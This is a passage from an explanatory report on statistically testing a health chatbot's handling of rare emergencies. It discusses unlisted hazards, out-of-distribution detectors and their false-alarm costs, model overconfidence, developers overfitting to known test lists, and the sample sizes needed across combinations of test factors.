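A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes serious harm can arise only in the listed strata. The 2,995 emergencies provide no evidence about unlisted hazards. Even if the assistant handled 100,000 random everyday conversations without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm in everyday conversations would be about 30 per million, 30 times the target.

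Developers can add hazards as they learn of them. Incident reports reveal the ones that someone has noticed. Monitoring after release can find others, and it covers far more conversations than any test. Both find a hazard only after it has occurred, so neither can protect the first person to encounter it. OpenAI warns that old conversations may be a poor guide to new ones after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. For a health assistant, a heat wave or an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease should therefore also trigger a review.

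### Can software detect out-of-range inputs in use?

A detector that runs during each conversation could flag an unfamiliar input before the assistant answers, so that the assistant asks a question, refers the user elsewhere, declines or stops. The detector needs only examples of normal use, not a list of hazards.

Detectors of unusual inputs work well when those inputs look very different from normal ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts. When set to catch 95% of harmful text, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts in tests with two collections of offensive language, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method. The detector added less than 6% to the running time.

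Even a 2% false-alarm rate is a burden when real cases are rare. If one message in 1,000 is out of range, the detector would raise about 21 false alarms for every correct one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant ask another question, but not if a doctor has to review each one. *CHILD* (2026) therefore gives a medical detector a fixed budget of human feedback as cases arrive.

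Medical inputs are harder because an unfamiliar illness can look much like a familiar one. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) found that detection appeared to be solved for intensive-care records very unlike the training data, but not for those only somewhat unlike it. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector that caught 95% of unfamiliar medical images also flagged 38% to 74% of familiar ones, depending on the collection. Language models present another difficulty because their training text covers almost everything, which blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs (*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, 2026).

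Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underestimated an emergency. Better measures of uncertainty are possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that assigned near-maximum uncertainty to symptoms matching none of its six categories, while the models' ordinary probabilities indicated more confidence.

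A detector is therefore a reasonable defense against inputs far outside the assistant's purpose, but a weak one against hidden emergencies. When a user describes a heart attack as indigestion, for example, the message looks like thousands of harmless ones.

### Tuning to the list

Once developers know the list, they may train on it until the assistant passes. For example, the Kenyan chatbots' perfect score after revision could mean that they had learned not to be swayed when users play down their symptoms, or only that they now handled those nine scenarios. Testing them on new scenarios could show which is true.

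A regulator could publish the hazards and strata but keep the cases secret. Hua and colleagues released half of their test publicly and shared the other half only with people who agreed not to distribute it. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain such collections. Keeping the cases secret prevents a developer from memorizing them, but not from neglecting hazards outside the list, so the secret set should include some hazards that the public list omits.

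Keeping the test cases secret also does not stop a developer from submitting new versions until one passes. If a developer submits five versions that each fail in one of every 1,000 emergencies, and each version is tested on 2,995 new cases, the chance that at least one passes with no failures is 23%. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more cases after each failed attempt.

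### The cost of combinations

Ten hazards, three presentations, four kinds of user behavior and three levels of detail make 360 combinations. Requiring 2,995 cases of each combination would bring the total to more than a million cases. At five minutes per case, even 3,000 cases would take a doctor 250 hours.

The specification needs fewer cases because it applies the strict limit to emergencies as a whole. Its 300 cases per hazard are enough to show that the failure rate for each hazard is below about 1%, provided none of them fail. Developers can also remove impossible combinations, as engineers did for the aircraft collision-avoidance system, or cover only pairs of factors, which would take at least 40 cases here.

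A few cases per combination can still reveal a high failure rate. Spreading 3,000 cases evenly across the 360 combinations would give each about eight. Eight passes offer little reassurance, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%. But if the model fails half the time on a combination, eight cases have a 99.6% chance of showing at least one failure, and the developer can then write more cases of that kind.
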